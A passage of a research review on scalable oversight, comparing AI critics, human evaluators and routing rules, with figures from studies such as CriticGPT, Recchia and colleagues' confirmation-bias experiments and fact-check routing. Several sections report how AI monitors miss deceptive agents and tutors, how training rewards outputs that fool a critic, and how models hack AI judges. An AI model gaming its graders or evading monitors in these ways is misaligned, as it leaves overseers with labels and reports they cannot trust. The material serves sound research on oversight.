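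That description seems too strong for this judge, because a judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of zero when the critic was wrong. The cases the critic gets wrong are also likely to be harder, which would lower the judge's recall even without deference. But the figures do not show that the judge improved on the critic. If recall can stand in for accuracy, the judge overturned 12.5% of the critic's correct verdicts and 46.6% of its wrong ones. This makes the judge more accurate than the critic only if the critic is right on fewer than about 79% of solutions.

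In the original successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later exchanges between proposer and critic, so one independent critique gives most of the benefit with less computation. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether longer exchanges would help if developers trained models on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on Google DeepMind's alignment blog, is about using debate in training this way.

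### Programmers working with CriticGPT

Two years earlier, OpenAI had compared a critic working alone with people using it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, kept a record of them, and then rated critiques of the altered programs. With this record, raters could tell whether a critique had found a real problem. OpenAI used the ratings to train the critic.

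The contractors who reviewed code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. In a further test, contractors could edit a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. The contractors' edits improved accuracy, leaving fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT produced alone, though more than contractors produced alone.

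The contractors' use of the form fits this result. They kept or deleted the critic's comments more often than they edited them or added their own. A programmer can test a comment about a particular line and delete it if it is false. When the critic misses a bug, there is no comment to test, so she has to find the bug as if she were working alone. The teams therefore removed many of the critic's false alarms but did little about the bugs it missed.

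Besides testing CriticGPT on known bugs, McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of flawless-rated answers. Some of the difference must come from the critic picking out suspicious answers, and most of it may reflect real flaws. But no one had recorded the flaws in advance, so some contractors may simply have been persuaded by the critiques.

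The programs in these tests were short, and current critics are far more capable than CriticGPT. The result is still useful because it separates finding problems, where people added little, from screening out false ones, where they made a worthwhile contribution.

### The test of plain deference

Plain deference means always adopting the AI's verdict. It takes almost no human time and is exactly as accurate as the AI. Any protocol, or set procedure for a person and an AI to reach a judgement together, should do better than this to justify the person's work. When some errors are worse than others, the comparison should use expected loss instead of accuracy.

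Researchers who compare assisted people only with unassisted ones do not apply this test. If people are right 55% of the time alone and the AI is right 75% of the time, those who copy its every answer improve by 20 points without overseeing anything. Some experiments also make deference an artificially weak baseline. In several studies of debate, the researchers had an AI adviser argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, so anyone who always trusted it scored 50%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that an evaluator in practice will usually face a system that argues for the answer it favours and is mostly right. Deferring to such a system is a harder baseline to beat, and at the time they knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten it with a modern frontier model.

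An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), seemed to pass the test of plain deference comfortably. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant. One set of questions, MMLU, came from specialised exams. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little to read a whole story.

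| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Participants beat the best version of the model by about 10 points. On the exam questions, they asked for single facts before asking the whole question, or asked the model separately whether each answer was true or false. They often cleared the conversation in between to keep the model from repeating itself. On the story questions, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

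The experiment was small, with each figure for people based on four participants who answered 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth participant in each group who did better alone than the model. This was reasonable, since they wanted to study people who knew less than the model, but it removed those whom the assistant was least likely to help. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible on a task that nobody can check. Some participants accepted confident false claims. When the assisted participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

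### Answering what one knows

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data and suggest a simpler explanation for the exam results. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. In the original data, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to lead to correct answers more often.

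The pattern has another possible cause, because people probably ask more about harder questions and get more of those wrong in any case. A rough calculation nevertheless suggests that the simple strategy could have been enough. Suppose participants know the answer to a share k of the questions, recognise that they know it, and guess among four options on the rest. Their accuracy of 57.2% alone then gives

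k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If they answer that 43% for themselves and accept the model's direct answer on the rest, and the model is equally accurate on both groups, they will be right on

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

of the questions. The observed figure was 75.4%, so participants could have reached it without ever finding an error in the model's reasoning.

For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the 76.8% participants achieved. With so few people and questions, this gap may be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if some participants were checking the model's answers against the story. They couldn't do this for the exam questions, which came with no text to check against. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the story questions.

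The simple strategy beats plain deference and is sensible as long as people know things the model does not. Its advantage disappears once the model knows everything they know. Checking a claim can still help after that, provided the evaluator is still able to check it.

### Seeing both sides of a question

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. Their first study gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded a first guess, questioned an AI assistant for as long as they wanted, and answered again. They knew that the assistant was usually but not always right. Asked directly beforehand, the assistant had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, so a participant who always adopted those answers would have scored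 75%.

Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the assistant, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all its answers. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the assistant got wrong. Their overall score of 71% implies that they also answered incorrectly on about 100 of the 576 questions it got right. Only about four in ten of their departures from its answers were therefore improvements, and more than half would have to be for overriding the assistant to raise accuracy.

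Only 40 of the 72 corrections, about a fifth of the assistant's original errors, came from good questioning. In these cases, participants caught the assistant contradicting itself or worked out the right answer from what it told them. In another 20, the assistant switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. The other 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information at all.

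Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not statistically significant. However, they were clearly more accurate than the others when the assistant's original answer was wrong. The conversation also moved them less towards the assistant's answer, multiplying the odds they gave it by about 3 on average, compared with about 5 for the others.

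An argument for each side may help because it shows the reader the objection to the AI's answer, and so what to ask about. The result comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, so it needs repeating, and alternative answers did little to help the raters in Shi and colleagues' study. Participants who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, since trusting a system that is right three times out of four usually works.

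### Twenty minutes of research

In the first study, participants could consult only the assistant, so they could not independently check what it told them. Participants in the second study could search the web. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a GPT-4-generated list of points to look up to help them test its answer.

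Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Twenty minutes of research produced no better results than accepting GPT-4's answer at once. Experts thought that only about 40% of the points on the lists would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Looking up the other points took time that participants could have spent on their own ideas.

When GPT-4's answer was wrong, participants also became more confident in it after their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. It happened even among participants who received a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

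A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so confirming one of them should raise an evaluator's confidence only slightly. Suppose that 95% of the statements in a correct answer are true and 80% of those in a wrong one. An evaluator who is 75% confident in the answer and confirms one randomly chosen statement should become only 78% confident. If the statement is false, her confidence should fall to 43%. Over many checks of wrong answers, confidence should fall overall, but participants' confidence rose. They may have chosen statements that were easy to confirm, or given too much weight to each success.

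Bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 may have been wrong on questions where the easiest material to find online is also misleading, so even an unbiased researcher could have grown more confident. Assistance that presents evidence without a verdict would at least not give the evaluator a conclusion to confirm.

Both studies used AI models from 2023. The paper names the first study's assistant as GPT-4 when introducing the study and as GPT-3.5 when describing the method. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the second study. Newer models contradict themselves less, so the questioning that produced many of the 40 corrections would probably catch fewer errors today. Newer models may also write better objections. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* that their results concern two simple protocols and provide little evidence about the prospects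 of better ones.

The second study included an extra group of ten people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 6 among those who saw GPT-4's answers with the list and 4 among those who saw them without it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The comparison is weak because the extra group had only ten people, but it suggests that seeing the AI's answer first may have held back the best researchers as well as helping the worst.

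## Dividing cases between the critic and the evaluator

An evaluator who never sees the critic's verdict cannot be swayed by it. A developer can keep the verdict from her by routing, which means choosing for each case whether to use the evaluator's judgement or the critic's. Usually the critic's verdict is used when the critic is confident, and the evaluator judges the rest. Her own judgement then decides every case she receives, but the critic's confidence determines which cases those are.

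### A threshold on confidence

Suppose the critic attaches a confidence to each verdict and the developer picks a threshold. Verdicts above the threshold become labels directly, and the evaluator supplies the label for all other outputs. Compared with using the critic throughout, accuracy changes by

(share of cases at or below the threshold) × (h − a)

where h and a are the evaluator's and the critic's accuracy on those cases alone. How well she would have done on the other cases makes no difference.

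Suppose the critic that is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs is confident about 800 of the 1,000. It is right on 760 of those 800 and on 140, or 70%, of the other 200. If the 200 go to an evaluator who is right on 75% of them, she gets 150 right, and overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If she also finds them harder than usual and is right on only 65%, overall accuracy falls to 89%.

Routing therefore helps only if the critic tends to be less confident when it is wrong and humans do better than the critic on the cases it is unsure about. Good calibration, meaning that verdicts given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, does not guarantee the first condition. A critic that is right on 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can divide its cases. Researchers often measure the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen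 correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 if confidence separates correct and wrong verdicts perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

A threshold does not account for what the evaluator is good at. Methods for "learning to defer", a problem Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, are meant to correct this. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier that predicts the answer together with a rejector that assigns each case to the classifier or a human expert. The training data include samples of the expert's decisions, so the rejector can learn to leave a case with the classifier when the classifier is unsure but the expert would probably do worse. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) deals with the choice among several experts.

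Mozannar and Sontag point out that it is hard to tell when to defer because the expert may have information that the AI system lacks. In the earlier example, the user had asked in a previous message for a summary that did not give away the ending. A critic that never received this message may be very confident that the missing ending is a flaw, so a confidence threshold would keep the case from the evaluator, who knows about the request.

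### Routing 1,918 fact-checks

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Their AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common judgement as its verdict and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. Three specially trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels by majority vote.

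The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Paid raters without special training judged the same sentences, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and their majority was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then used the human majority on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the human majority on 71.3%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant gain over the AI alone.

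The result meets both requirements, since the AI's accuracy fell along with its confidence and human accuracy fell less. However, the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to overstate it. Routing at a range of thresholds below 0.74 was also more accurate than the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on a single threshold. An appendix gives the human majority's accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but the routing result depends only on the humans' accuracy on the 280 sentences.

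### What to show the evaluator on the hard cases

The AI rater could still help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though its own verdicts on those sentences were worse than theirs. Jain and colleagues assigned a separate group of about 72 raters to each of ten conditions. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the conditions.

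| What raters saw | All 280 | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements did best when it was right, but they did much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Raters still over-relied on the AI when they were also shown its confidence score, even though the score was low. Raters who saw only the overall judgement and the confidence score also over-relied on it.

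Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. They raised it where the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. An AI system can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a rater who sees the page but not the conclusion can avoid repeating the mistake.

Two other forms of help had little effect on raters' accuracy: search results without selected quotations, and a pair of complete AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The two arguments gave raters twice as much to read as any other form of help, and some raters may have ignored them.

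Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate their over-reliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Unassisted raters with the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4% without it), but raters with the same bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still did significantly worse than them on those sentences. Raters also took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than without help.

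The researchers then collected more ratings with the search results and evidence, and again took a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these answers brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. This is two points above routing with unassisted raters, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement, since the unassisted result came from the first round and people from earlier rounds could join this one.

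A later round suggests that it explains a good deal. The raters were more experienced by then, and their unassisted majority vote brought routed accuracy to 90.3%. Routed accuracy was 90.5% when they saw evidence, and 88.9% when they saw evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence. Routing still helped, since all three figures are above the AI's 87.7%, but evidence added almost nothing. On the 280 sentences, the full output significantly lowered individual accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who sets a threshold and a form of assistance for new raters would therefore have to retest both as the raters improve and whenever the critic changes.

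### Four more correct answers in 952

Fact-checking may suit routing unusually well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,886 items from nine sources, including science exams, logic puzzles, questions about long stories and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI answers came from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the human answers from 420 paid raters. The researchers dropped one source from the routing test because the AI answered 98.3% of that source's items correctly. They set the routing thresholds on 40% of the remaining items and measured accuracy on the other 952.

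The AI was right on 68.9% of these, the human majority on 49.9%, and the best routing rules on 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four items, and Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size would detect a true effect that small only 5.4% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether routing helped, but it does rule out a large benefit from these rules on these items.

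The gain was small partly because the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items. With the accuracies above, the figure would have been about 15.5% if their errors had been independent. But even 8.9% left room for a gain more than twenty times as large as the one observed, so the rules also failed to find the items on which people could help. The two requirements for routing were not met on different kinds of task.

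On the conversations with a possibly deceptive assistant, the AI's confidence barely predicted whether its verdicts were right. The researchers tried 39 ways of computing confidence, and none gave an AUROC much above 0.5. In one of the three sets, records of AI agents that might be carrying out a hidden harmful task, the AI was highly confident but right only 59.4% of the time. Recalibration can lower the scores to match the AI's accuracy, but it cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones when both have similar scores.

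On a mixed set of 191 items from all the kinds of task, the best confidence score did well, with an AUROC of 0.81. Low confidence marked the questions that were hard for the AI, but it did not show which of them a person could answer, and people also struggled where the AI was unsure. On 122 of the test items with the lowest confidence, the AI was right on 37.7% and the unassisted human majority on 35.2%. Both got all 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic problems, wrong. The errors did differ across the 122 items, since someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have been right on 53.3% of them.

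The results for individual sources fit this explanation. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on questions that required a web search, the task most like the fact-checking in Jain and colleagues' study. That is about three more correct answers out of 180, which accounts for most of the total gain. In the other routing experiment on safety-related tasks, by Shi and colleagues, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

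Xu and colleagues also read through the disagreements. In the conversations with a covertly manipulative tutor, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address. The AI noticed technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links that looked like teaching material. A rule based on the type of threat might therefore work where one based on confidence does not, although nobody has yet tested it on new conversations. The raters were laypeople, and specialists might have made more corrections on the science questions.

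### Errors that no human sees

Developers want more from human oversight than accuracy. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences that went to humans. The other 125 were above the threshold, so no human judgement could change them. Even if the raters had judged all 280 sentences correctly, accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%.

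The developer could show evaluators more sentences by raising the threshold, but above a certain point their verdicts would replace more of the critic's correct verdicts than its wrong ones. At the threshold that produced the most accurate labels in this study, more than half of the critic's mistakes were in sentences the evaluators did not see. A developer who looks only at the 280 sentences would not learn this, because the critic's error rate on cases it is unsure about is a poor predictor of its error rate on the rest.

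Newer AI judges make confident errors too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested AI systems on choosing the better of two responses. Between 25% and 41% of GPT-6's errors came with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. For JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities without text, the range was 12% to 21%.

Li and colleagues also routed cases by JEV's confidence, but sent the uncertain ones to GPT-6 instead of to a person. JEV sent 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The routing rule doesn't require the second judge to be human, and a developer who cares only about accuracy and cost will often prefer another AI system. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure first searches the web, and only the cases that remain uncertain go to a human.

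A second AI system may also be a poor check on confident verdicts. According to Li and colleagues' summary, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three other AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

The problem gets worse if the critic also chooses which part of a case the human sees. In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break items into smaller questions, answer them, and pass on those where its confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined all the answers into a verdict. One item was a conversation in which an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model turned it into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson. Another was the record of an agent that moved money to an unauthorised account. The model turned it into 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks,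 and answered all of them itself with high confidence. No one was asked whether the tutor or the agent was behaving suspiciously. The method gave the wrong verdict on all 17 deception items in the test.

Training can further weaken a routing rule. A person reviews an output that leaves the critic unsure and may reject it, while an output that completely fools the critic is approved without human review. If the model under training learns from these labels, training will tend to reward it more for fooling the critic completely than for leaving it unsure.

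### A random sample of confident verdicts

People could also review a random sample of the cases where the critic is confident. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) recommends such audits for a system that sends only parts of a case to humans. It notes that AI errors are correlated across cases, so the same fault can pass unexamined many times.

Suppose the critic is wrong on 1% of its confident verdicts. The probability that a random sample of n contains no errors is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer needs

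0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 reviews. The total number of confident cases hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For 100,000 confident verdicts, 299 reviews are about 0.3% of the work.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, each review has a 0.5% chance of finding an error, and the developer needs 598 reviews. The table shows how the number of reviews grows as errors become rarer.

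| Critic's error rate on confident cases | Reviewer recognises every error | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

In the fact-checking study, about 7.6% of the AI's confident verdicts were wrong, so 38 careful reviews would probably have included one of them.

An evaluator will also dispute some verdicts that are correct. Of 299 confident verdicts with an error rate of 1%, about 296 are right. If she wrongly disputes a quarter of these, she raises about 74 false alarms and finds two or three real errors. Judged by her disagreements alone, the critic would look far worse than it is. The developer therefore needs a more reliable judgement on the disputed cases, for instance from specialists with more time. They could review a few hundred outputs even if they could not review all of them. The evaluator should also judge each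 output before she sees the critic's verdict, just as Tan and colleagues recommend recording the human judgement before showing the AI's reasons.

If 299 fully reliable reviews find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Measuring the rate takes more reviews than detecting that errors exist. The developer would need roughly 1,500 reviews to estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point.

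Checking the sample also corrects few labels. If 1% of 100,000 confident verdicts are wrong, there are 1,000 wrong labels, and a sample of 299 would contain about three of them. The audit is worthwhile if the developer acts on the results by raising the threshold so that people see more cases, retraining the critic, or no longer using it for a type of case.

Random sampling is weakest against rare errors that do great harm. Suppose 1% of the confident cases concern payments, and the critic is wrong on 20% of these and on no others. Its error rate over all confident cases is 0.2%, so the developer would need to review 1,497 random cases for a 95% chance of finding an error. If the developer suspects that payments are a problem, reviewing 14 random payment cases gives the same chance. A sensible audit would take extra samples from the categories where mistakes would do the most harm, and keep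 some purely random reviews for problems nobody has thought of.

### Sending what the critic cannot predict

Reviews of randomly chosen cases also show where human judgement adds something, which a developer can use to improve the routing rule. Tan and colleagues study where to use human judgement in peer review. An AI system assesses ten aspects of every paper, such as originality and the evidence for its claims, and a human reviewer comments on only a few of them. The task is to choose which aspects the human should comment on to best predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

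One might send the human the aspects on which the AI and people usually differ most. Tan and colleagues show that this is the wrong criterion. Under a linear model, the value of asking about a single aspect is proportional to

β² × Var(u)

where u is the part of the human's judgement that the AI's assessments do not predict, and β measures how strongly that part affects the overall score. The variance of u is the residual uncertainty. An aspect is worth human time only if both factors are large.

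Suppose the AI always rates clarity exactly two points higher than a human would. The developer can subtract two points and would learn nothing more by asking a human. Now suppose the AI gives every paper a 6 for originality, while humans give half of the papers a 5 and the other half a 7. The gap is only one point, but the AI's rating contains no information about which papers are more original. If both aspects matter equally to the overall score, the human should assess originality.

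Tan and colleagues tested the criterion on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They used three inexpensive AI models that were poor reviewers on their own. One, GPT-5-mini, recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. Predictions based on its separate assessments of the ten aspects differed from the average reviewer score by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 with human judgements on all ten. For the other two models, human judgements on three aspects brought the error within 0.013 points of the error with all ten. When humans judged only two aspects, choosing the two with the largest predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than choosing them by the criterion.

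When choosing three aspects, the criterion always selected the evidence for the paper's claims, its originality and its significance. A fixed rule naming these three does equally well, so this experiment does not show a benefit from adapting the choice to each paper. An AI system extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from the same reviews, which makes prediction easier. In a stricter test, Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' average score. Three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement from adding all ten. But agreement with past reviewers does not show that the resulting decisions would be good.

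The same reasoning can apply to whole cases. A critic's low confidence is a reason to consult the evaluator only if her answer is likely to add information to the critic's. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI and the majority of unassisted humans were both wrong on all 11 low-confidence questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so using the majority's answers gained nothing. In the conversations with a manipulative tutor, people sometimes had information that the AI lacked, but its confidence gave no reason to consult them. To estimate what people add, the developer needs cases that both people and the critic have judged, including ones where the critic was confident. A threshold rule never sends those confident cases to people, which is another reason for random reviews.

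The criterion can miss rare but serious problems, because an ethical problem in one paper out of a thousand has almost no effect on the variance. It never selected ethics and societal impact, since only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed the subject and the human judgements therefore hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that whoever is responsible for the decisions should name such aspects in advance and always have a human assess them. In their data, this added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points.

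## Training labels that carry the critic's judgement

Routing leaves a record of which labels came from a person and which came from the critic. If a developer instead shows the evaluator every output together with the critic's verdict, the database lists every label as hers. When she defers on nearly all of them, one can argue that the labels are the critic's judgement under a human's name:

1. A reward model learns from the labels, whatever process produced them.
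2. A deferring evaluator gives nearly every output the label that the critic would have given it.
3. Her few overrides do not change what the reward model learns.
4. The developer therefore gets the same reward model as from the critic alone.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The claim that only the labels matter fits pipelines that store no reasons. But it is false if the developer also uses the evaluator's confidence, or excludes from training the outputs on which she and the critic disagreed, because her judgement then affects training without changing a label.

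Whether her labels match the critic's, and whether her overrides make a difference, are questions that a developer can test.

### The replacement test

The developer can take a finished set of labels, replace every human decision with the critic's verdict, and count the labels that change, which are the cases where the human overrode the critic. This replacement test requires only a record of the critic's verdicts.

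Suppose the critic is right on 90% of 10,000 outputs and the evaluator overrides it on 600. Replacing her with the critic would change 6% of the labels. If 300 of her overrides were right, she corrected 300 of the critic's 1,000 mistakes and introduced 300 of her own, which changed which labels were wrong but left accuracy at 90%. If 450 were right, accuracy would rise to 93%.

The number of changed labels therefore limits how much she can have improved the labels, but does not show whether she improved them at all. To find out, the developer needs reference labels for the 600 overrides, but not for the other 9,400 outputs.

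A more thorough version of the test is to train two reward models, one on her labels and one on the critic's verdicts, and compare their scores on new outputs. The models may differ even when the two sets of labels are equally accurate overall. For example, if her 300 correct overrides all concern medicine and her 300 mistaken ones all concern law, her labels are more accurate than the critic's on medicine and less accurate on law.

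### When a few overrides change the reward model

Suppose each label is a choice between two answers, and 800 of the 10,000 comparisons set a confident medical answer against a cautious one. The critic always prefers the confident answer. If the evaluator reverses a share q of these 800 choices, and the reward model sees no other relevant difference between the answers, the scores that fit the labels best satisfy

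r(confident) − r(cautious) = ln((1 − q) / q)

If her 600 overrides are spread at random over all 10,000 comparisons, about 48 fall among the medical ones. Then q is 0.06, and the reward model still scores the confident answer 2.75 points higher, though the overrides have narrowed its lead. If all 600 are among the medical comparisons, q is 0.75 and the cautious answer scores 1.10 points higher.

The preference flips once she reverses more than half of the critic's choices within a group the reward model can recognise. Overrides that depend on something the reward model never receives, such as a user's earlier message, can only act as noise in its training.

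Very few verdicts may be enough to create such a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned one point, a rejected answer earned nothing, and "I don't know" earned half a point. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, which the models could answer correctly, but a strict AI judge rejected 11 of these 12 answers. After training, one model, Llama, refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states it had known, on questions outside the training set. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

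Yue and Vance then copied a more lenient judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 questions, much as an evaluator overriding the judge would. Llama refused 90% of the unseen questions about former capitals when all 12 answers were marked wrong, and 5% when all were marked right. Overrides on 1.6% of the training questions could therefore have kept Llama answering almost all questions in the category.

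The corrections would have had to be nearly complete, however. With a copy of a stricter judge, Llama refused 97% of the capitals when all 12 answers stayed rejected, 85% when four did and 31% when none did, so an evaluator who corrected eight of the 12 verdicts would have achieved little. The other model, Qwen, responded more gradually, with refusal rates of 76%, 41% and 15%.

A grader's mistakes hardly carry over to new questions when they have no pattern. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones the grader accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of the model's wrong answers, the same as chance.

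In these experiments the verdicts served directly as rewards, with no reward model in between, and the answers were only a few words long. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studied human corrections to the labels used to train a reward model. GPT-4o first labelled pairs of chatbot answers. In each of five rounds, the researchers added human labels for another 4% of the training pool, chosen from the pairs where the reward model's scores suggested that GPT-4o had made a mistake. Simply mixing these in raised the reward model's agreement with human preferences from 75.0% to 75.8%. Agreement reached 87.7% when the researchers also counted each human label four times and left out doubtful AI labels.

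This fits the threshold of one half, since a few corrections cannot outweigh the critic's verdicts on similar outputs if most of those verdicts stay in the data. The third premise is therefore true of scattered overrides and of corrections that cover only a small part of a recurring mistake, but not of an evaluator who consistently overrides the critic on one recognisable kind of output.

### How training shifts the outputs

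An evaluator usually defers because of the critic's past record, but training changes the outputs that the critic has to judge. Suppose a critic is right on 20% of outputs of one kind, perhaps answers that cite invented sources, and on 99% of all others. If this kind makes up a share s of the outputs, the critic's overall accuracy is

0.20s + 0.99(1 − s) = 0.99 − 0.79s

Initially, 2% of outputs are of this kind and the critic is 97.4% accurate overall. If the critic rewards these outputs and their share grows to 30%, its accuracy falls to 75.3%, although the critic itself has not changed. That is barely better than the evaluator, who is right on 75% of outputs. If she is also right on 75% of this kind, using her judgement there and the critic's elsewhere would give 91.8% accuracy. But if she only knows the original 97.4% figure, she will keep deferring to the critic.

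The shift does not require a large reward. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model under training close to its starting point. If β is the weight of the penalty and outputs of this kind score Δ more than the rest, full optimisation multiplies the odds of producing them by

exp(Δ/β)

Growth from 2% to 30% multiplies the odds by 21, so Δ only has to be about 3β.

Outputs of this kind become more common only if the critic wrongly approves them. If it wrongly rejects good outputs, the model stops producing them, as Llama stopped naming former capitals. The critic's measured accuracy may then rise, because the model no longer produces the answers the critic would have misjudged.

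In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics, using rewards from an AI judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The strongest judge accepted 16% to 22% of wrong solutions at first and 47% to 54% later in training. The other judges accepted 76% to 99% by the end. The models' accuracy on new problems did not clearly improve under any judge. Under one small judge, it fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer.

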